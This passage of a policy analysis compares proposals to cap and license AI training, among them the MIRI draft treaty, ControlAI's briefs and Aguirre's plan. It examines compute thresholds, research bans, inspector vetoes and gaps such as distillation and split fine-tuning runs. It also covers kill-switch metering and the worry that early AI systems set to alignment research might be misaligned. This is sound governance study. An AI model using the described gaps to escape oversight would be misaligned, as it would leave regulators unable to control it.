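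The rates of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the training computation needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. For each of several levels, the MIRI researcher fitted a line over time to the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training computation. The median slope is a 16-fold improvement a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement of which levels matter most is about 60-fold. The researcher expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

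These estimates are fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that it overestimates progress, partly because developers are more likely to have trained recent models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's writer, who has worked on several of the published estimates, guesses that progress is about tenfold a year with all training included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

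Catch-up progress is still the kind that matters most to inspectors, who worry that a small laboratory will reproduce what once took an enormous training run. If a cap stops everyone from training larger models, small developers can catch up with the best model that existed when the rules began, but they can't surpass it by copying.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a more hopeful argument. It finds that some improvements save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. The main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design for text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as a 2023 budget, gives a 352-fold saving. At that budget, the switch accounts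 for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a change in how developers divide computation between bigger networks and more data.

If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from developers spending more on a few good ideas, and a cap that stops budgets from growing would slow improvement as well. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion extrapolates across five further powers of ten, and it leaves out gains from better data and post-training. Epoch AI's writer also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. Even the paper's own results imply a 2.23-fold improvement a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which would loosen a cap elevenfold in three years.

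### Why the agreement restricts research

As algorithms improve, a regulator could lower the cap every year, but the limits would eventually reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose slowing the improvement by restricting research. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend them because AI ability grows through both computation and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let ability keep growing through the other.

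Besides steady improvement, they worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of such a jump, whereas with a steady threefold improvement they could see the limits weakening each year. Another fear is that a breakthrough outside deep learning, the family of methods behind current neural networks, could make the limits useless.

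Article VIII restricts research of four kinds:

- training methods that would greatly raise the ability of general-purpose systems or greatly cut the computation they need
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise to evade the limits on size
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip research is on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less electricity and is easier to hide. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled activities and pass the work to the division. States could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general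 abilities.

Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China could interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Licensed runs may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest that someone had broken the rules.

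The precedents are mostly American. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or using their own inventions. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a gentler model that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

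### Objections to the research restrictions

The Supreme Court has never decided whether secrecy by default violates the American constitution's protection of free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Court could rule. The case for secrecy is weaker in AI, where private companies and universities already share most of the basic knowledge. The US government also treated cryptography as a military article and restricted its export, but relaxed that policy in 1996. Scher and colleagues accept that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work.

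Enforcement would be hardest where the danger is greatest. A large secret project would need many researchers and chips, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. But Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few people with ordinary hardware. Their count of 5,000 covers the people who now build the largest models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues put the number with at least basic technical knowledge in the millions or tens of millions.

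Forbidden work would also be hard to separate from permitted work. Epoch AI's writer thinks that most of the recent gains may have come from better training data, and cites Surge AI, which supplies such data and had more than $1 billion in revenue. The agreement's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data, so Article VIII could cover this work. But cleaning medical records for an application is permitted, and the same technique might improve a general model. Officials would have to judge how a technique could be used long before anyone used it that way.

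Someone who accepts the argument about scale might prefer a narrower rule. If most progress came from two or three changes in design or in the balance between network size and training data, the agreement could ban work on new general-purpose designs and allow routine engineering. That would deal with sudden jumps, but slow improvements would continue, and the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to offset them.

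### What a count of training computation leaves out

Even if methods stayed fixed, the number of FLOP in a training run would be an incomplete measure of what a system can do, partly because a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer at run time. Caputo argued in January 2025 that companies were turning to this approach because returns from larger pre-training runs seemed to be shrinking. He cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, the short pieces of words that models process, and that leading models had already used about 15 trillion. Some researchers disputed that pre-training had reached a limit. But if ability comes increasingly from run-time reasoning, more companies could build powerful systems below the legal thresholds, and regulators would no longer have a short list of large developers to watch.

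The MIRI agreement does not count run-time computation or changes to prompts as training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially, but this needs to be rechecked for every later model. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies directly to run-time computation, with connected networks counted as one system. But the limit is high enough that a system could perform the 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP that o3 probably used on one test question in 10 to 100 seconds.

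Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is another gap. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Epoch AI's writer gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training computation. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek-V3, a developer could copy most of its ability for about 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. Nobody knows whether it would. A run of that size would need approval, and inspectors would see the training data and could reject the method. Nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP, and the large models that serve as teachers would remain in use.

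Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further, allows something similar in small steps. The agreement's limits apply to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV adds successive runs together. A developer with 16 H100s could do ten runs on the same model, each just under 10²² FLOP, in about ten weeks. The total would come close to the post-training limit, but no run would need approval. Neither article would prohibit an eleventh run, even if it took the total past the limit.

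### Counting all the computation behind a model

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines training computation as every calculation that could have changed the result, including those for data preparation and earlier models. A fine-tuned model inherits the total of the model it started from, and a distilled model inherits the total of its teacher. If an AI wrote part of the training data, that AI's total also counts, unless a person has significantly changed the material.

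Suppose a developer uses gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, to write examples for a small model, then trains that model with 10²² FLOP. The MIRI agreement would count only the 10²² FLOP. Aguirre's method would count slightly more than 5 × 10²⁴, which is far below his own cap but five times the MIRI cap. A regime that combined his method with the MIRI cap would therefore ban almost any new model, even a small one, that learned from the output of a large existing model.

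The method has its own gaps. Aguirre does not count discarded trial models, so a developer could train a hundred models and report only the best one. The MIRI agreement counts large searches of this kind as training. A full history also needs records that chips alone can't supply. Inspectors can measure how hard a cluster is working, but not whether a person or a model wrote the training text, and internet text increasingly mixes the two. Aguirre would start with good-faith estimates from developers and later move to totals that the chips certify cryptographically.

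Even a complete count of the computation used to train a model would not capture better methods, which get more ability from the same amount. Regulators need some way to see how much force a cap has lost. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest broad tests of ability for this purpose, although they reject tests as the main trigger for a halt. When a model reached a given level with less computation than any before it, an expert panel would lower the cap to match, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

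The scale that Ho and colleagues built could serve as the measuring instrument. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability, A, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(s × (A − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and s is how sharply the score rises as the gap between ability and difficulty widens. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to 1,324 results on 38 tests makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The formula reduces ability to a single number, which is a weakness for a regulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its overall rating predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. A panel that adjusted the cap by average ability could miss a small model that was ordinary at most things but exceptionally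 good at breaking into computer networks.

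## How a licence is granted below the cap

Under a licensing system, a regulator decides whether to allow work before it starts, rather than regulating models after release. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a licensing system for the most advanced AI in which developers register with a government body and follow its required practices when training and deploying a model. The hybrid proposals license different things. The MIRI agreement licenses individual training runs, ControlAI would license developers, data centres and applications, and Aguirre would vary the requirements by type of system.

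### An application under the MIRI agreement

A company that wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP applies through its government. Under Scher and colleagues' Article IV, the government reports the run to the CTB before it begins. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the CTB can request any other document.

CTB staff examine this material at the training site or through a secure channel. The developer supervises them, and a log records who looked at what. The CTB may refuse the run if its staff can't see enough of the data. Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the CTB also approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports each one it makes.

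Inspectors representing the United States and China then go to the training facility to check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. These methods include the design of the network, the way the developer selects or generates data, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the division of work among chips. Both sides must approve in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or demand changes.

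The CTB may monitor the training run and ask for the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If the run uses more than 16 H100-equivalents, the chips must be in a declared facility, where the CTB may check that they are doing what the company reported. It may use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. After training, the CTB may test the model, mainly to learn whether the agreement's limits need revising.

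The CTB can grant a presumption of approval to whole classes of work, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. For all other work, Article IV sets no deadline for a decision and almost no criteria. It names two faults, too little access to the data and a method that is not on the list, but an inspector can refuse an application that has neither.

### ControlAI's three licences

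ControlAI's policy brief requires a licence for training runs starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap, so every run that needs this licence would be illegal under the MIRI agreement unless the CTB made an exception. An applicant submits detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risk turns out to be unacceptable. The plans must match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The American version of the brief omits the reference to Seoul and calls for plans that fit the system's intended use.

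A compute licence covers cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s in the 16-bit format. Licensees must track their hardware and know who their customers are. A data centre just below the limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training-licence threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer trying to avoid that licence by using unlicensed data centres would have to spread the run over many small sites.

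The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product involves no significant gain in capability. ControlAI's American brief adds the conditions that developers declare their intended purposes and economic sectors, and that the application be substantially similar to one that already has a licence. The declaration is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval only for one harmless use. Automatic approval spares the regulator from reviewing thousands of routine products, but none of the versions explains how to decide what counts as a significant gain.

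Unlike the MIRI agreement, this third licence could cover software that makes a model more capable without changing its weights. Under ControlAI's scheme, such software would count as an application with upgraded capabilities, and the company would need real approval for it.

A licence does not lift ControlAI's four prohibitions, whose wording varies. One forbids systems without a safety case, a structured argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. In what must be a slip, the American brief forbids development "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which literally allows only the systems that nobody can show to be safe. Another prohibition forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems, "particularly" those that humans did not write directly. *A Narrow Path*, the longer plan behind the briefs, has a narrower version of this rule. Its writers explained in an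 online discussion that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not hand-written programs. A reader replied that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI products are found systems. The exemption therefore helps ordinary software companies, but hardly any applicant for a training licence.

### Aguirre's graded permissions

Aguirre bases the requirements on three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. Systems strong in only one property are the least troublesome. *Keep the Future Human* gives the examples of an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very able, a small language model, which is only general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two properties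 are more useful and riskier, and would "require major efforts to manage". Aguirre would bar the development of AGI, which combines all three. The most dangerous systems still allowed would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability both before development and before deployment.

Size still matters in this scheme, though less. Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human* suggests that an international agency could set standards for all training and use of AI above some threshold and below the hard limit. The appendix does not specify the threshold.

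The grading is harder to apply before training than after it. A developer can decide in advance to build a narrow system, or to withhold the tools that would let it act alone, but can't decide a model's intelligence in the same way. An application would therefore have to rely on an estimate of the model's intelligence, and the regulator would have to grade the model again after training.

Aguirre also describes a technical way to make a licence expire. Under what *Keep the Future Human* calls metered training or inference, the authority permits the chips to do a fixed amount of work, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and they stop when it runs out unless the authority renews the permission. If the instalments are small enough, the developer needs a new licence almost continuously, and the authority can turn the model off by not renewing it. This addresses a reader's complaint about *A Narrow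 Path*, that a company holding its own kill switch may be slow to use it because stopping costs money. Metering requires secure controls that today's chips lack, and Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years of development to make such controls reliable against a state that tries to break them covertly.

### One run under the three schemes

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their limits, the run would last about 58 days on 100 H100s. It would take a year on 16 undeclared chips, so the company has good reason to use a proper data centre.

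| Scheme | Before training | During and after training |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Report of code, data and FLOP; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; whitelisted methods only | CTB may monitor, take checkpoints and test the model |
| ControlAI | No training licence; the data centre may need a compute licence | Four prohibitions apply; no application licence for products |
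| Aguirre | Depends on the planned autonomy, generality and intelligence | Regrading if the model proves more able than planned |

Under the MIRI agreement, whether a run can be licensed could depend on how the company divides the work. If the company used the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve DeepSeek-V3, it would use five times the limit for further training on an existing model, and no inspector could approve the run. A new model could also break the rule, because Article II defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training. A company that used 3 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²³ for later refinement would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, so the text covers more than they intended.

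The company's 100 chips perform 9.9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in the 16-bit format, just below ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence, and about twice that in the 8-bit format. The briefs do not specify a format, so it is unclear whether the company would need this licence. The run is a twentieth of the size that would require a training licence. The application licence covers only products built on a licensed model, so other companies could build on this company's model without permission. The prohibitions would still apply, including the one on systems without a safety case, but the company would not have to file its safety case before starting. A regulator would probably learn of a breach only after the model existed. The briefs mention "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside the compute thresholds, which might bring a small but very capable model under the rules, but they set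 no score.

The company's run is 2,000 times smaller than Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the licensing decision depends on the product. A chatbot that answers questions under supervision is general and perhaps highly intelligent, which puts it in the middle group. Giving the same model tools and letting it run a business alone would move it towards the forbidden combination without any further training.

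The MIRI agreement makes the heaviest demands on a run of this size, and ControlAI's scheme makes the lightest. The MIRI agreement supervises models that ControlAI leaves largely to general prohibitions, and it forbids, without a special exception, models that ControlAI's scheme would allow under supervision.

### How a whitelist freezes methods

A list of permitted methods makes inspection easier, because inspectors can compare a training program with approved techniques instead of judging whether a new technique is dangerous. However, licensed developers cannot use a new method until the CTB adds it to the list, and either the United States or China can veto the addition.

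That would delay safety improvements as well as gains in ability. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models less likely to deceive their users. It changes the weights, so it counts as a training method, and nobody could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the CTB approved it. The CTB would have to judge it largely from small experiments, but some methods show their full effect only in large runs, as the switch to the transformer did. A technique that looked harmless at 10²¹ FLOP might prove powerful at 5 × 10²³. A cautious CTB would therefore have reason to reject any method it had not seen at scale, and nobody could demonstrate one at scale without a special permit.

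Scher and colleagues would accept most of this drawback, since their agreement is supposed to stop general-purpose models from getting better. They also expect some progress despite the bans, and see monitoring medium-sized runs as a way for the CTB to keep up with it. Their position is consistent, but it gives the CTB an awkward task, because the agreement is meant to last until researchers have solved alignment, perhaps for decades, and alignment research needs to try new training methods on models of some size. The agreement exempts safety research, but the text mentions only "safety evaluations", which test models and don't necessarily train them.

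### What happens when one inspector refuses

Article IV requires both sides to be present and to approve in writing, so either government can block a run without giving a reason, even by not sending anyone. American and Chinese companies have some protection, because if a Chinese inspector refused American runs for commercial advantage, the American inspector could refuse Chinese runs in return. A company in France or Japan lacks this protection because it needs both approvals but its government has no inspector who could do the same.

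An appeal would not help much. Article XI lets any state raise a concern about how another is applying the agreement, and the other must explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the Executive Council, where the United States and China must both agree to any action, so the state that refused the licence could also block the remedy.

Scher and colleagues see the double veto as necessary to get the two powers to take part. Neither trusts the other, so each needs to see for itself that a licensed run is what its owner claims. Council membership could grow, and they expect other powerful states to bargain for a seat. They also point out that American law already bars some private businesses from operating without inspectors present. Two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every commercial nuclear power plant in the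 United States, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without federal inspection staff on site. However, those inspectors work for the government of the country they inspect and have no rival industry at home to protect. A deadline and a short list of permitted grounds for refusal would limit abuse of the veto while still letting both powers inspect. The draft has neither, though it leaves many details to later annexes.

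### What the inspectors learn

Training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and under the MIRI procedure a foreign government's representative sees both. The draft bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, requires the CTB to prevent copying, and sets stricter access rules for sensitive material such as health records, bank data and classified information.

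Other articles undercut these protections. Article X requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. A company could limit this sharing by insisting that CTB staff read its code on site, so that the CTB never held a copy. But the CTB may also demand checkpoints, which contain the whole model. Article X would require it to pass these on, while Article XIII provides that states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article VII provides for less intrusive monitoring of sensitive military data centres, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but Article IV makes no such allowance. An intelligence agency doing a licensed run would have to admit a foreign inspector from the United States or China.

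Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their plan and argue that an unrestrained race would be worse. The whitelist would make some leaks less harmful than they are today. If every licensed developer must use methods from the same list, a rival gains little by seeing which of them a company chose. Leaked data would still help a rival, because the list does not make one company's data available to others, and good data is a large part of what distinguishes one model from another.

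### Whether the regulators can be independent

ControlAI relies on national regulators that can refuse a powerful company. It would turn the US government's AI Safety Institute into an agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by several commissioners with staggered terms, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than one seat above half. But the agency could draw its funding from fees on the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does in part. ControlAI argues that fees align incentives and speed up decisions. However, very few companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so refusing one might cost the regulator a noticeable part of its income, and it is not obvious that a regulator of dangerous systems should aim for fast decisions.

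In the British version, ControlAI calls the regulator independent but puts it under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, which also aims to grow the AI industry. Ministers could pressure the regulator through its budget or appointments unless a statute prevented them.

Critics of the plan doubt that an independent regulator is possible in China. Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party and to ministries that may want a national company to succeed, and local officials who gain from investment and growth do much of the daily enforcement. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, and things improved only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI laboratory with similar local backing might get help preparing its safety assessments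 or delaying an inspection. A licence for a training run would then depend on documents that nobody independent had checked.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests a way round the problem. The two agencies that oversee it also sit within Party-led ministries, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work alongside them under treaty, so other countries don't have to rely on the agencies alone. The MIRI procedure is closer to this arrangement than ControlAI's is. It doesn't need an independent regulator in China, because an American inspector reads the code, or in the United States.

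The system's weakness is collusion between Washington and Beijing, rather than capture by a single company. The Director-General of the CTB decides which activities are safe enough for a presumption of approval, but either government can veto the decision. The two governments also jointly appoint the Director-General and can recall them. If both wanted more capable models, nobody else in the system could stop them from loosening the rules.

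Something like licensing without an independent regulator already exists in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It also notes that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The government could therefore delay a model by request, and companies had no statutory standard they could meet to get it released.

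## Exceptions above the cap, and how the limits can change

Ordinary licences under the MIRI agreement stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the CTB can let certain kinds of work exceed this cap. Other proposals would let a single international project go further than anyone else, and governments might one day lift the ban on superintelligence. The numerical limits can also change, but the voting rules make it easier to keep a limit than to tighten it.

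### Carve-outs for work judged safe

The CTB can ease approval for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. Under Article IV, paragraph 4, such a "carveout" can also permit a run above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with CTB oversight and again subject to an American or Chinese veto.

A carve-out removes the presumption that a run above the cap aims at superintelligence, but the ordinary licensing duties remain, including approval by both inspectors. Each government therefore has two chances to refuse, once when the CTB creates the carve-out and again when the developer is ready to train.

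Article IV sets no maximum size for these runs and no test of what counts as safe. It is unclear why safety evaluations need an exception from a limit on training, since testing a model usually involves no training. Presumably evaluators want to train an existing model further to see what a malicious user could make it do. But the agreement limits post-training separately, to 10²³ FLOP, and paragraph 4 mentions only the Strict and Monitored Thresholds. A hospital group that wanted to adapt DeepSeek-V3 for diagnosis with 5 × 10²³ FLOP couldn't tell from the text whether an exception would allow it.

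### Telling a narrow model from a general one

These exceptions assume that a model can be very large and still narrow. The exemption for applied research in Article VIII depends on the same distinction, and one of its examples, scientific discovery, could include discoveries about AI.

Self-driving cars are a fairly easy case. The model takes in camera images and produces steering and braking commands, so nobody can ask it to plan a cyberattack, however large it is. A model that marks tumours on scans is similar. A harder case would be a company that wants to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, to train a model that reads patients' notes and medical journals, discusses cases with doctors and plans treatment. That model would have a narrow purpose but broad abilities, because it would have to learn language, a good deal of biology and chemistry, and how to reason through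 a long problem.

Before training, officials could check how much of the data was general text and whether the model would produce free text or choose from a fixed set of answers. During training, they could test checkpoints on tasks outside medicine, such as programming, and pause the run if the model did well. The agreement leaves the choice of criteria to the Director-General. An exception also requires officials to predict, before training, the abilities of models larger than any the agreement otherwise allows. The FLOP cap was meant to make such predictions unnecessary.

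The Future of Life Institute proposes counting how many of Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. AlphaFold is better than any human at working out how proteins fold, but it is neither autonomous nor general, so it scores 1. The total would not be enough to decide on a carve-out, because very different systems can get the same score. A car that drove itself better than any person might score 2, for autonomy and intelligence, and so might the medical adviser, for generality and intelligence. A regulator would have to give most weight to generality, which is the hardest of the three to judge from a training plan. A stricter rule would allow carve-outs only for models with a fixed type of output, such as steering commands or tumour locations. It would be much easier to enforce, but it would exclude the adviser, which might be more useful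 than a model that locates tumours.

### One project allowed to go further

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much larger exception. States would forbid training above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, everywhere except at one secure international institution, MAGIC. A lower threshold would trigger national oversight and audits. MAGIC would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 were at the level of GPT-4, and try to make them easier to understand and limit what they could do. Its first goal would be models that matched existing abilities and were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones, and if not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. It would release narrow scientific tools before general systems and share the benefits among all member states.

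The main attraction is that research on large models could continue without a race. Miotti makes this argument in *Taking control*, where the cap on everyone else gives the consortium time to be careful. But neither proposal names an outside body to judge whether a model is safe enough for the next step. Miotti's consortium would also help stop others from developing advanced AI illegally, so it would both build the most dangerous systems and police potential rivals.

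Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though it would be less secure. They acknowledge that safety research could be dangerous too, because a leaked technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states, which is in tension with the promise to share the benefits. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb.

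Later plans change who controls the project or what it may build. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would put most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. States would keep ways to stop that organisation, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases, partly to prevent it from becoming a tyranny. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory. It would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist, with no exception for the laboratory, so the joint project would not be a way round the ban on superintelligence.

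The last phase of *A Narrow Path* aims at "transformative AI under human control". According to the plan's summary, the world will by then have prevented "rogue" superintelligence, which leaves open whether people could build a superintelligence they did control. In a comment on the plan, one reader described its core idea as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project, with a ban on competitors and a focus on long-term stability. The reader suggested that industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD, the plan's international project, could sell shares and subscriptions. That would probably win over some companies, but would also give the only legal developer a commercial reason to hurry.

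Scher and colleagues argue that neither a joint project nor licensing alone can replace a halt, because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. They would accept a joint project only as part of the eventual end of the ban. Yet their clause on activities that the Director-General considers safe is broad enough to cover a joint general-purpose training run above the cap, if the Director-General, Washington and Beijing all approved. Article I would still forbid a run aimed at superintelligence.

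### When the ban could end

The public statement of October 2025 would lift its prohibition only after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, but its signatories seem to interpret the first condition differently. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the statement would only require adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the same release, wants science to establish how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that a developer might take much longer to meet than Russell's.

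The second condition, strong buy-in, has no agreed measure. According to Hardin, a poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show this, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want companies to compete under rules. The statement also doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong buy-in, or in which countries.

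The conditions in the MIRI paper are more detailed, though Scher and colleagues describe them as open to debate. Aguirre's appendix in *Keep the Future Human* covers the smaller step of raising the limit on computation.

| Proposal | What must come first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Years of success in alignment research; consensus that the methods work on superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and spread; a globally monitored project | The Executive Council |
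| Hausenloy and colleagues | Proof that MAGIC's present models are safe, before it builds stronger ones | Not specified |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Safety at a level such as provable guarantees, before the limit rises | An international agency |

Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting the ban. Their conditions appear in the paper's discussion, not in the agreement's articles. The only legal way to lift the ban is an amendment, which takes effect when the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban before the conditions were met, or either could keep it in place after everyone agreed that they had been met. Neither the public nor the other member states would have a vote.

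The requirement for a record of success in alignment also conflicts with the cap. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where a failure might be impossible to reverse. Years of success with small models would then be weak evidence about superintelligence, and the cap prevents researchers from working on anything much closer to it. MAGIC's gradual approach is a response to this problem, but it requires somebody to build the more capable systems.

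Some researchers hope to shorten the halt by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable systems would pose the danger the research is meant to remove. They concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they designed the agreement for a long halt because leaders could still end it early if they later thought a shorter one was enough.

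Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban might also end because leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere abandoned the agreement to build superintelligence first, even if no one had met the conditions for doing so safely.

### Who can change the thresholds

Under Article III, the Director-General can propose changes to the technical rules, but either of the Executive Council's first two members can block a proposal. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

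Suppose that on 1 March the CTB discovers a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth. To maintain the same protection, the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the Monitored Threshold from 10²² to 10²¹, and the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to two. The United States wants to keep the new limits. China refuses, perhaps because it doubts the finding or has a large run planned. At the end of March the old limits return, although the method still works and nobody has shown that it is harmless. The old limits would also return if China wanted to keep the new ones and the United States refused.

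The disagreement would do less harm inside the licence band, because the American inspector could still refuse a run of, say, 5 × 10²³ FLOP. No inspector would see a run below 10²² FLOP, even if it used the new method to achieve with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP what used to take 9 × 10²². Using the method might break the research restrictions, but they could be enforced only if someone found out.

The emergency order would also be hard to carry out in time. The agreement gives states 120 days after it takes effect to find and consolidate their larger clusters. An order extending to clusters of three to 16 chips would last only 30 days, so owners who expected a disagreement could wait for it to expire.

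The Director-General might issue the same order again on the thirty-first day, since nothing in Article III forbids it. But Council members also have a general power to veto CTB decisions, and the text does not make clear whether one of them could use it to cancel an emergency order on the first day. Article XIII also allows the Director-General to publish detailed information if they think it may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction, and this could put pressure on the government that refused by embarrassing it.

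Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. This is a good reason to require consensus for raising a limit, but the draft applies the same rule to lowering one. Instead, an emergency tightening could stay in force until both powers agreed to cancel it. That would give a cautious Director-General great power, since one friendly government could keep a mistaken limit in place indefinitely. The drafters worry about overzealous officials imposing needless restrictions. As a compromise, the cap could fall each year on a fixed schedule, at about the expected rate of algorithmic progress, unless the Council agreed to stop it. The cap would then keep falling if the Council disagreed, and the Director-General would need emergency powers only for sudden jumps in progress.

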